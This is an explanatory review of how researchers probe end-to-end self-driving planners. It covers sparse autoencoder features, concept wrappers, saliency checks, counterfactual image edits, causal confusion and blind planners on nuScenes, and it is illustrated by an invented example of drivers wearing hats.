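The patches in the planner's front end are 16 pixels wide, and at 15 metres the whole mirror is about two thirds of a patch wide. The brim, the mirror housing and some of the road beside the car would all share one embedding, and the brim would be a smudge less than two pixels deep. A person looking at the image couldn't tell the brim from a headrest. If this planner slowed down behind the hat-wearer at that distance, it would almost certainly be responding to a dark smudge rather than to a hat.

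A hat is easier to see through the rear window. A brim 35 cm wide at 15 metres would cover 19 pixels, slightly more than a patch, and a pretrained network might recognise it. Higher resolution would also help, since the mirror at 15 metres is 27 pixels wide in the original image, before it is shrunk. The answer is therefore specific to this planner and shouldn't be extended to commercial cars with sharper cameras or more of them.

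The planner also receives only one image at a time. It has a record of its own motion but not of the other car's, so it cannot represent that the driver ahead has been weaving. A hat is visible in a single frame, so such a cue would be more useful to this planner than to one with a memory.

Its training recordings probably contain too few hats to teach it the association, though. The 250,000 samples come from at most 2,037 clips, each 20 seconds long. If every clip showed one driver ahead, and the drivers were like those in the invented first city, about 214 would wear hats. About 12 of those would be erratic, compared with 5 among the same number of bareheaded drivers. Most of the 12 would do nothing odd in any given 20 seconds. Waymo's researchers selected the clips for unusual events, which could raise these numbers, but the network would still have little to learn from.

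Even if the planner had a hat feature, the autoencoder might not reveal it. Of the autoencoder's 384 features, 125 were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, and the researchers left these out of the groups. A hat feature would probably be among them. The autoencoder also has no more features than the layer has units, which limits how well it can separate features that share units. In the example with two units, an autoencoder with only the features "red light" and "car ahead" would have represented a brim as a car at a red light.

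### When a car ahead stands in for a traffic light

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS, a planner that chooses among a large set of possible paths. For each path, it predicts separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and obeying traffic lights. They placed their autoencoder just before this scoring to see which features affected which score.

Several features responded to a car directly ahead, but they differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. A car's colour could become a proxy for how it will behave if, say, white vans in the recordings often stopped without warning. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report whether colour affected the driving.

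Motzkus and Bernhard then replaced the strength of each feature with its average and measured how much every score changed. The car-ahead features influenced the collision and progress scores, as they should, but they also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attributed this to the recordings, in which a car close in front often coincides with an intersection or a traffic light. The planner had apparently learned to use the car as evidence about the light.

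This feature is more like the hat example than anything in the one-camera planner is. It seems to respond to a recognisable object, which the planner uses partly as a proxy for something else. Recognising cars better would not remove the problem, just as recognising hats better would not help in the sunny city.

It is less clear that the planner is making a mistake. People also infer a red light from a line of stationary cars, especially if a lorry is blocking their view of the light. The planner would be making a mistake if it gave more weight to a stopped car than to a plainly visible green light, or if it went through a red light because nobody ahead had stopped. The experiment did not test either case. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The method keeps a link between a feature and a score if the link is strong compared with the strongest link to the same score, so it could keep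 a link to the traffic-light score even if no feature changed that score much.

Motzkus and Bernhard next tried to improve the driving by removing features. They chose feature 177, which had a negative influence on several scores, and two others closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in scenes built from real recordings.

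| Score (higher is better) | With autoencoder | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became more cautious. It stayed on the road more often and had fewer collisions, but it covered less ground. This is good evidence that the three features affected the driving, and the change required no retraining. However, the paper does not say what the features represent, so it is unclear whether the planner had been relying on an object, a road layout or a pattern of pixels.

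Part of the improvement may also come simply from disturbing the planner. Without an autoencoder, GTRS scored 0.524. Inserting one with 256 features lowered the score to about 0.497, even though its reconstruction captured 99.5% of the variance in the planner's activity. Another autoencoder, with 1,024 features and a slightly worse reconstruction, raised the score to 0.552 with no features removed. The gain of 0.069 over the original planner is therefore promising but not decisive. Removing three random features would have been a helpful comparison, but Motzkus and Bernhard do not report one.

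### Looking for cars with a single unit

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored features against labelled parts of images, because it is easy to see a false pattern in the scenes that activate a feature most. They studied three driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop as well as what the car should do. They labelled 300 images from 50 drives in four cities, using maps and other vision networks to mark most of the objects automatically.

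They looked for the single unit of a dictionary that best located each of four things: cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. They picked the units using one set of drives and tested them on another. The score was

F1 = 2 × area both marked and labelled / (area marked + area labelled)

A perfect match would score 1. Their best dictionary averaged about 0.35 across the four, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder averaged 0.24. With the best dictionary, roads scored about 0.67, so the other three averaged only about 0.24. If a unit marks an area equal to the area the cars occupy, a score of 0.24 means that only 24% of what it marks is car. Roads are easy to match because they are large and nearly always in the lower part of the picture, so a unit that marked the same region in every image might score fairly well.

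These are weak results for some of the most common objects on the road, and a hat would be harder to locate. They don't show that the models lack a category of cars, because a network may need several directions to represent one. Tao and colleagues designed a dictionary in which each unit is a block of up to four directions. In two of the models, blocks located cars better than single directions did at every sampled layer, although blocks also have an advantage because they contain more numbers. An engineer searching for a single hat feature could therefore miss a category that the model represents with several features.

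Larger combinations of units did better. Simple classifiers using all the active units together could often determine whether a car was ahead or in the same lane, and whether a light was red or green. The average scores were 0.72 for the relations and 0.73 for the states. Separating "car" from "ahead" is a step towards the combination a full object category needs. But in the one combined test, "ahead and in the same lane", the researchers joined the two answers themselves, so the models may never do so.

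Tao and colleagues also edited the activity of one model in two scenes where its plan led to a collision. In one, they strengthened a direction within a block that responded to the backs of cars, and the car slowed and avoided a box truck. In the other, they removed a block associated with roads, and the car slowed, changed course and missed a UPS truck. Both edits worked with three different random seeds.

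The researchers say they selected these cases by searching through edits for ones that worked. Each case covers a single four-second plan. The edits were also large. The first changed the activity by more than ten times its original size, and the second by about two and a half times. Changes that large put the network into a state it might never reach on the road. The results show that the block can be used to slow the car, but they are poor evidence that the network normally uses the block to decide when to slow down.

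### Concepts chosen in advance

Researchers can avoid the problem of naming features by choosing the names first. Taş and Wagner did this in *Words in Motion* for networks that predict how road users will move. They looked for directions in the networks' activity that matched features people can describe in words, then used those directions to steer the predictions. These networks are relevant to the hat because expecting a driver to be erratic means predicting how they will move.

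The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, builds named concepts into the driving model. Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the network goes into the middle of an existing planner and turns the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must use to choose a path. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts, and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov, one of the Motional researchers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners.

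The team tested CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, using an early experimental planner that had known weaknesses. MIT News reports that the tests took place on a private track, and Tomov adds public roads around Las Vegas. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator assumed that the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, although no vehicle was there.

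In another test, an emergency backup system stopped the car every time it came to a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but the display suggested otherwise. Later analysis confirmed that the backup system had braked, and according to MIT News the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. However often this happened, the stops would have looked like good evidence that the planner recognised cyclists. The display led the safety driver to take more care around cyclists, and in a larger online study it helped people without expert knowledge predict what the car would do.

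These are the most practical results of any study of this kind, but a concept's name may not describe what it represents. It is unclear what "approaching stopped vehicle" represented once the cone was gone. Tomov treats it as a mistaken representation of a vehicle, saying that the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its past training data. The planner could also have been responding correctly to something else about that stretch of road that had often appeared with stopped vehicles in training. As with the frog and the pellet, deciding between these explanations would require knowing what in the scene activated the state.

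CW-Net could report a hat only if someone had included hats among its concepts. If the original planner reacted to hat brims, that reaction might appear as a slightly higher score for "approaching stopped vehicle". The display would then correctly show that this score made the car brake, but a passenger would still misunderstand why it braked.

### Random networks and memorised scenes

Sparse autoencoders have drawn much criticism in language model research, where the method is older. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to untrained language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on standard automated tests of interpretability as features from trained models. Some of the apparent meaning must therefore come from the text itself and from the way the autoencoder sorts it. The same could happen with driving models, because even a random network produces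 different activity for a dark motorway and a bright junction. An autoencoder could turn that difference into two features that seem meaningful when judged by the scenes that activate them most.

Neither Gagvani and colleagues nor Motzkus and Bernhard report this comparison for their planners. In the closest test, Gagvani and colleagues used their features to help the planner choose among its 50 paths. The features reduced the average error by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% for the raw activity without any autoencoder and 2.86% for a network of the same design that started from random weights and learned the task directly. The autoencoder's features were somewhat more useful, but most of the improvement was possible without them.

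The features can also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same language model with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A "hat" feature that appeared with one seed but not another might reflect the autoencoder more than the driving model. An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. Tao and colleagues found that one type of autoencoder reconstructed their models' activity less accurately than another but matched the labelled objects and relations better.

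Memorisation is a particular danger with driving data, which contain many nearly identical frames from the same journey. Motzkus and Bernhard found signs that some of their autoencoders had learned to recognise particular recordings, and they chose the size of their dictionary partly to avoid this. The driving model may also have memorised recordings. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, a study of robots that handle objects, reports that further training on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger datasets encouraged more general features. A feature that is active in 50 frames of a man in a brimmed hat might represent hats, or it might represent one particular recording. Checking whether it is also active in frames of hats from other drives would help to distinguish the two.

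A probe may be the better tool for an engineer who already suspects that hats are a problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests to a language model more reliably than sparse autoencoder features did, particularly for unfamiliar kinds of request. An autoencoder can reveal a cue nobody had suspected, but it is most likely to find cues that are common in the recordings and have a large effect on the network's activity, and a hat brim less than two pixels deep meets neither condition.

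## What happens when the image is changed

An engineer who suspects that a hat in the image affects the braking can test the driving model without looking inside it. She edits the hat, runs the same trained network on the new image, and compares the new plan with the original. If she has changed only the hat, any difference between the plans is the hat's effect. Changing only the hat is difficult, though, and even a perfect edit may not show whether the model responded to a hat or to a dark curve.

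### Which parts of the picture steer PilotNet

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) describe a way to map the parts of the image that influence the steering of PilotNet, as NVIDIA later called its 2016 steering network. PilotNet has five layers that scan the image for patterns, each producing a set of maps of where its patterns occur, and three more that turn the result into a steering command. The team averaged the maps within each scanning layer, enlarged the top scanning layer's average to the size of the one below, and multiplied the two point by point. They repeated this down to the original image, so only places that are active in every scanning layer stay bright.

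The bright regions of the maps included lane lines, the bases of parked cars and, on a road without markings, the grass at its edge. A crosswalk line running nearly straight across the road stayed dark. One map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the training data contained nothing like it as far as the team knew.

This calculation leaves out the three layers that produce the steering command, so a bright region might have had no effect on the steering. To check, the team took 200 images, cut out the bright regions with a margin of 30 pixels, and slid them sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they slid the whole image. Sliding only the background had a much smaller effect.

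The shift test is good evidence that the regions contain what PilotNet steers by, but it cannot show whether PilotNet recognises the objects in them. Sliding a parked car also slides the dark line where its tyres meet the road, so a network that follows dark lines would react in the same way as one that recognises cars. Bojarski and colleagues conclude that PilotNet learns to recognise relevant objects, which is more than their test supports. Similarly, an engineer could use a bright spot on the mirror of the car ahead to see where to look, but the spot could mark a hat, a headrest or the edge of the mirror.

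Researchers call such pictures saliency maps, and some kinds are less informative than they look. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods of producing them on image classifiers. In one test they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and in another they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights became random. Two simpler methods passed. With others, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

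The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and learns nothing. Adebayo and colleagues did not test PilotNet's method, and the shift test supports that method in a way a map alone could not. But lane lines, the bases of cars and the border of a lawn are all strong edges, so a map that highlights them is weak evidence of anything more than edge detection. The crosswalk line that stayed dark in the map is better evidence, because an edge detector would have marked it. Researchers still use the check with random weights, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

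### Speeding up and shuffling video

When two explanations fit the result of one change to the input equally well, a second change can sometimes distinguish between them. In 2018 researchers tried this on a small network that predicted steering and throttle from ten frames of video from a left and a right camera. They wanted to know whether it had learned to use optical flow, the direction and speed at which each part of the picture moves, without being trained to calculate it.

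The first test changed the speed of the video by skipping frames or inserting new ones. Faster video led to sharper steering and more throttle, and slower video led to gentler steering and less throttle, so both outputs seemed to depend on optical flow.

The researchers then changed the order of the frames. Reversing the video made the network steer the other way, and shuffling the frames removed the steering almost completely. The throttle hardly changed in either case. It also kept responding to the speed of the video when the frames were shuffled, which optical flow cannot explain. The researchers concluded that the throttle depended on how much each pixel varied over time. A pixel with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four frames has a variance of 125, whatever order the frames come in.

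The network was small, and the researchers used only clips where it already predicted well. Other measures that do not depend on frame order would also fit the throttle results. Still, a network that appeared to sense how fast the road was passing may only have measured how much the picture flickered. Removing the hat is like changing the speed of the video, because the expected result is the same whether the network detects a hat or just a dark curve. The engineer also needs an edit that would produce different results in those two cases.

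### Deleting road users

In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo tested whether networks that predict a self-driving car's path depend on road users that should not matter. The networks work from a map and the tracked positions of everything moving or parked nearby. Because the networks receive no camera images, the researchers could delete a car from the input without leaving visual traces.

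Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user that might influence the self-driving car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant. The researchers deleted the others and measured the distance between the car's real path and the closest of six predicted paths.

For the MultiPath++ network, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. This understates the effect because the error fell in 43% of scenes, offsetting many of the increases. The average size of the change, up or down, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the six networks tested, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%. In most scenes the error changed by less than 0.1 metres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and by as much as eight.

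The networks did distinguish between relevant and irrelevant road users. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, the average change was 0.145 metres for the relevant ones and 0.051 metres for the others. Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons why deleting the irrelevant ones had any effect. The networks may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Nearly empty scenes may also have been rare in training. In some scenes, the networks seemed to use parked cars to work out where the road was, because their predictions broke the rules of the road shown on the map when those cars were removed.

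This last explanation makes it harder to call a road user irrelevant. A row of parked cars may not cause a driver to do anything, but it shows where the road ends. The labellers were also told not to trace chains of causes. In a queue of five cars, they were to mark only the nearest, even though the self-driving car could soon have to brake if the first car did.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, replace the human labellers with physics. Their method audits a planner without retraining it, and starts by estimating whether each detected road user could affect the car's path:

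ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, and π measures how far the road user overlaps the corridor the car is about to drive through. τ approaches 1 as a collision becomes imminent and is zero if the two will never meet. ω is a weight for the type of road user, with more for pedestrians and cyclists. The audit then removes the road user from the planner's internal list, recalculates the path, and scales the change so that the most influential road user in the scene gets 1. Leaving out a term for variation between conditions, the suspicion score is

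score = influence × (1 − ρ)

The score is zero whenever ρ is at least 0.6. For example, a van parked well off the road with ρ = 0 and an influence of 0.8 would score 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the audit would flag it. A car directly ahead with ρ = 0.9 would score zero no matter how strongly the planner reacted to it.

Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on artificial scenes, using a simple planner they had built to brake for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards only in sunshine. Of the objects the audit flagged, 95% were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of all shortcuts. When objects were flagged by influence alone, only 34% of the flagged objects were shortcuts, because the planner also reacted strongly to cars it was right to brake for.

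Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner, on 81 frames containing 4,016 detected road users. Removing a physically relevant road user changed the planned path by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. However, removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average. They take this as a sign that the planner occasionally relies heavily on irrelevant road users. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the frames averaged about 50 road users each, and the largest effect among dozens will usually be well above their average.

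Removing the flagged road users raised the planner's average distance from the recorded human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues say such a small change shows that open-loop error is a poor measure of what a planner relies on. Some of the flagged road users may also have been useful, like the parked cars that show where the road ends.

The audit could not detect the hat's effect on the planner. The hat-wearer's car is directly ahead, so its ρ is high, and the audit gives road users with a high ρ a score of zero. Even without that rule, the audit removes whole road users, and a planner should react when the car ahead disappears, whether or not the hat affects it. To test the hat's effect, an engineer has to keep the car and change a few pixels inside it.

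### Repainting part of a scene

Image generators can now make such changes, as when Gagvani and colleagues turned traffic lights red, but the quality varies between tools. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate three programs for removing objects from driving images. DiffuEraser averaged 3.40 out of 5, RORem 3.65 and ObjectClear 4.61. The gap was widest for shadows, reflections and glare, which ObjectClear removes along with the object. These traces can spoil a test, because a red glow on the road still indicates a car after the car has been removed. Once the researchers discarded edits with such traces, the removed objects no longer appeared in the driving models' written reasons.

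Edits to the weather and to large objects can also pass inspection. In *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a generator removed the car ahead, added a pedestrian, or changed the scene to night or rain. Two people checked every image and rejected only 1.82% of the first attempts. Video is harder to edit because an object has to keep the right shape and position from frame to frame. *Realistic and Controllable 3D Gaussian-Guided Object Editing for Driving Video Generation* (2025) reports that earlier methods often produced unrealistic or imprecisely placed objects, and offers an improved method. *SceneCrafter* (2025) edits several camera views together. For large collections, *HorizonWeaver* (2026) automates part of the checking by enlarging each altered pedestrian and using a vision-language model to assess whether the person looks realistic.

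Yang and colleagues measured how much their edits changed image features, dividing the size of the change for each pair of pictures by the size of the original features. In DINOv2, the general vision network, changing a car or pedestrian had 0.43 times the effect of changing the light or weather. In a compact summary of DINOv2's output, which they trained to help plan and score paths, the ratio was 1.41. Training for driving therefore seems to make features more sensitive to road users and less sensitive to appearance. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because DINOv2 describes each patch of the image separately, and nightfall changes every patch while a pedestrian covers only a few. A strong response to a missing car also does not show that the features represent it as a car.

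Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed 3,062 objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and measured how far the path planned by NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 moved. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. In one scene, removing a tennis racket moved the path more than removing any other object.

The racket result is tentative. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, and the ranking of objects changed considerably when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds. Only about 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. The test conditions were also unusual, because the model received a single still image with every camera except the front one blanked out. Larger objects tended to have larger effects, but removing them also meant repainting more of the picture. Repainting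 an empty stretch of road of the same size would help to separate the effect of removing an object from the effect of repainting.

A driving model can respond to traces of editing that people cannot see. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes versions of PilotNet that kept improving in a simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. Like comma.ai's model, the network had learned to steer by the distortions in shifted images. These distortions, some too subtle for people to notice, appeared in both its training data and the simulator.

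To measure this, the team recorded a highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the road should drive in the same place in both simulations, while one that follows the distortions should drift towards wherever the human drove. If the human drove a metre from the centre on each side and the network drifted half a metre the same way, it scored 50%. Scores were often above 50%, but fell below 5% when the team trained the network to follow the centre of the lane instead of the human's path.

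PilotNet learned this response because its training images contained the distortions. A driving model that was never trained on repainted images has had no reason to learn what repainting means, but an unfamiliar texture could still change its output. Because the hat is small, even a slight flaw in the repainting could have as large an effect as the hat.

### An edit series for the hat

In the invented hat example, the engineer could start with clips of an elderly man in a dark brimmed hat driving steadily. The model slows down behind him, but not when she replaces him with a bareheaded young driver in the same car. Five further edits would help show why.

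The table gives the predictions for the four things the model's internal state might represent. The percentages in the last column are predicted risks of erratic driving for a model that has learned the first city's figures, judges age correctly nine times in ten, and counts any headgear as a hat. The prediction is 7.5% for the original driver and 2.0% for the bareheaded young one.

| Edit | "Dark curve" | "Hat" | "Elderly driver" | "Driver likely to move without warning" |
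|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brim removed, crown left on the elderly driver's head | Does not slow | Slows | Slows | Slows as before (7.5%) |
| Brimmed hat on the passenger seat, bareheaded young driver | Slows | Slows, unless the model also tracks who is wearing it | Does not slow | Does not slow (2.0%) |
| Bareheaded elderly driver | Does not slow | Does not slow | Slows | Slows less (3.8%) |
| Young driver in a pale cap | Does not slow | Slows | Does not slow | Slows slightly (2.8%) |
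| Brim-shaped sticker on the rear window, bareheaded young driver | Slows | Does not slow | Does not slow | Does not slow (2.0%) |

The sticker and cap tests together show whether the model is responding to "dark curve" or "hat". It is harder to tell whether it is responding to "elderly driver" or "driver likely to move without warning", because the predictions differ mainly in degree. If the model slows in proportion to the extra risk, it should slow about a third as much for the bareheaded elderly driver as it did with the original image, and about 13% as much for the young driver in the cap.

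Effects that small require many clips. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d that varies between clips with a standard deviation of s, at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about

n = 7.84 × (s / d)²

If the model slows by 1 metre per second behind the original driver, the predicted effect of the cap is 0.13. With a standard deviation of 0.5, she would need about 116 clips to detect it, and about 20 for the bareheaded elderly driver. If the model uses random seeds, she should also run each clip with several of them and average the results.

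The clips should end before the recorded car begins to slow. Otherwise its ego status already shows it slowing, and the model may keep braking after the hat is removed. Each edit has to change the hat in every frame, both in the mirror and through the rear window, since any hat left unchanged could still cause braking. To check the repainting, the engineer could erase the hat and paint the same hat back in. If this changes the braking, the editing itself is affecting the model.

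The edits should also change one property at a time. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) includes this rule in its instructions for generating test images, so that possible biases are not mixed up. Age is the hardest property to isolate, because making a driver look older changes the hair, the skin and perhaps the posture. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's decisions to stop for pedestrians with the model's separate estimates of their demographic characteristics. This test can reveal a difference in treatment, but different pedestrians also wear different clothes and stand in different places. An edited pair of images can keep the street and the clothes the same, and using many different faces makes it less likely that a detail of one face,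 such as a grey beard, explains the result.

These comparisons cover only plans for the next few seconds. To see how a whole encounter would unfold, the engineer would need new video that reflects what the car does next. Driving world models can generate this video, but *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) finds that they struggle to show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, unless they are also given evidence from what actually happened next.

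The results may fit none of the columns. A model that slows for both the sticker and the cap could have one detector for dark curves and another for hats, or it could be mistaking the sticker for a hat. As with the headrest, sharper images would help distinguish these explanations. A model that does not slow for the hat on the seat might have failed to detect it, or might have recognised it and correctly treated it as harmless. The braking is the same in both cases, so the engineer would have to run a probe for hats on the same clips to tell them apart.

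## Tests under changed conditions

Edited images show how a trained model treats one cue in one scene, but not whether the association it has learned would hold in another town, or whether it would have learned the same association from different recordings. To find out, researchers change the training data, the model's inputs or the world it drives in. Most of this work concerns the car's own speed, which a model can exploit far more easily than any cue about the driver ahead.

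### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on this video could learn to brake when the light is on, and it would match the recordings very well. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it can't prompt the model to start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

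Causal confusion occurs when a model trained to imitate a driver relies on a correlate or effect of the driver's action instead of its cause. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, but its experiments used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. The experiments added the demonstrator's previous action to the input, in the games as a small number on the screen. Demonstrators often repeat actions, so the previous action is a good predictor of the next one. In Pong, networks given the previous action predicted held-out moves better than networks without it. Across the tasks, though, networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did.

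De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another team's driving experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network. Collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the network given the past path also needed more than twice as many interventions, 2.94 compared with 1.30.

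Their remedy lets the model test which parts of its input cause the demonstrator's actions. If the input has n separate parts, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or eight for three parts. They trained one network to act with any subset of its input hidden. To choose among the subsets, they either let the network play with different ones hidden and favoured those that scored well, or asked the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. In Pong, playing was enough for the method to discard the number and keep the ball and paddles. The method works best if the input already comes in meaningful parts, and it is disputed whether "hat" is such a part for a driving model.

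The definition concerns the causes of the demonstrator's action, not the causes of danger. If drivers in the first town kept back because they saw the car ahead wandering, the hat was only a correlate, and a model that slows for it counts as confused. But if they kept back because they distrusted people in hats, the hat did cause their slowing, and a model that slows for it has learned the actual cause of their behaviour. In that case, asking the drivers what to do would confirm the habit, while scoring the model on how well its journeys went might remove it.

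### Cars that stopped and stayed stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in a model trained to drive in the CARLA simulator. The model received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and it learned to imitate a program that could read the exact position of everything in the simulator. Sometimes the model stopped, for instance at a red light, and never started moving again.

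The inertia problem occurs when a driving model stops and fails to start again because it has learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating. Suppose a car waits at a light for 30 seconds while a camera records ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the right action is to stay put, so the rule "speed is zero, therefore don't accelerate" fails only when the car should move off. The share of journeys that ended this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best model was the one trained on 10 hours of driving, rather than 50 or 100.

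The team then moved the model to a town and weather it had not seen. The table gives the share of journeys it completed.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The model's performance dropped only a little in an empty new town, but its reactions to other road users transferred much less well. Slowing behind someone wearing a hat is one of these reactions, so it may transfer poorly too.

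Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that the model reacted better to cars of common types and colours, though they give no figures. The model imitated a program that worked from positions, so colour presumably played no part in the demonstrations. Cars in rare colours were probably just harder for the model to recognise. A model could treat drivers who wear hats differently for the same reason, without having learned anything about how they drive.

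As a partial remedy, the researchers trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, in addition to receiving it as a number, so that it had to learn visual signs of when to move. This raised the share of completed journeys from 66% to 90% in the empty new town. In regular traffic the share rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

Both papers are dated, and their small networks drove in games and an early simulator. The papers show that imitation can produce these failures, but they are poor evidence of how often current models have them.

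### Planners with no cameras

In 2023 researchers found the same weakness in a benchmark widely used to compare end-to-end planners. The nuScenes dataset contains about 1,000 short scenes, recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Its open-loop test covers the next three seconds of driving, and the main score is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a planner without camera input. It received only 21 numbers, of which twelve described the car's recent positions and headings, six described its velocity and acceleration, and three gave the command to go left, right or straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres. VAD and UniAD, two leading planners that use six cameras, had average errors of 0.37 and 1.03 metres respectively.

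The blind planner had slightly more collisions than VAD, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, but the difference is only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision measure was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares and registered collisions on about 2% of the paths that people had driven without hitting anything.

The blind planner was given a command based on the path it had to predict. The command was "left" or "right" if the human driver went on to move more than two metres to that side within three seconds. The recent positions also came from that driver, who could see. The error was 0.35 metres without the command and 0.97 metres with only the recent positions and headings. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" and offer it as a criticism of the test.

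Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment without the past positions. Their blind planner, Ego-MLP, received only ego status. They also measured how often a planned path crossed the kerb.

| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
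| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, ego status only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The last row is not a trained model and only drives straight on, but its average error was lower than that of both planners that had to rely on their cameras, because 73.9% of the data shows a car going straight. The results in the kerb column look more sensible, since driving straight on does badly at keeping the car on the road and UniAD did better than the blind planner.

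### What the blind planners prove

A blind planner can do well on nuScenes, so a good score there is no evidence that a planner uses what it sees. VAD may still use its cameras, because a planner that uses them can get the same score as one that does not.

Li and colleagues therefore tested VAD itself by replacing every camera image with a blank one. It could no longer detect objects, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and kerb crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the camera images did help, mostly in the minority of scenes where going straight on was wrong.

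They also gave VAD false speeds. The average error was 3.19 metres with the speed halved, 3.20 with it raised by half, and 6.16 with it set to zero. These errors are what one would expect if the planner simply scaled its path in proportion to the speed it was given. When the speed was set to 100 metres per second, it planned positions that were wrong by 113, 206 and 306 metres after one, two and three seconds.

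Some sensitivity to speed is right, because a faster car does travel further. But VAD's cameras also showed how fast the car was moving, and it is worrying that the model apparently gave this evidence very little weight when it conflicted with the speed value it was given. In a simpler planner that the same researchers built, adding ego status also changed what the network learned from its images. The strongest activity in its internal map of the scene shifted from ahead of the car to around and behind it. The researchers suspect that the network had stopped learning much from the cameras.

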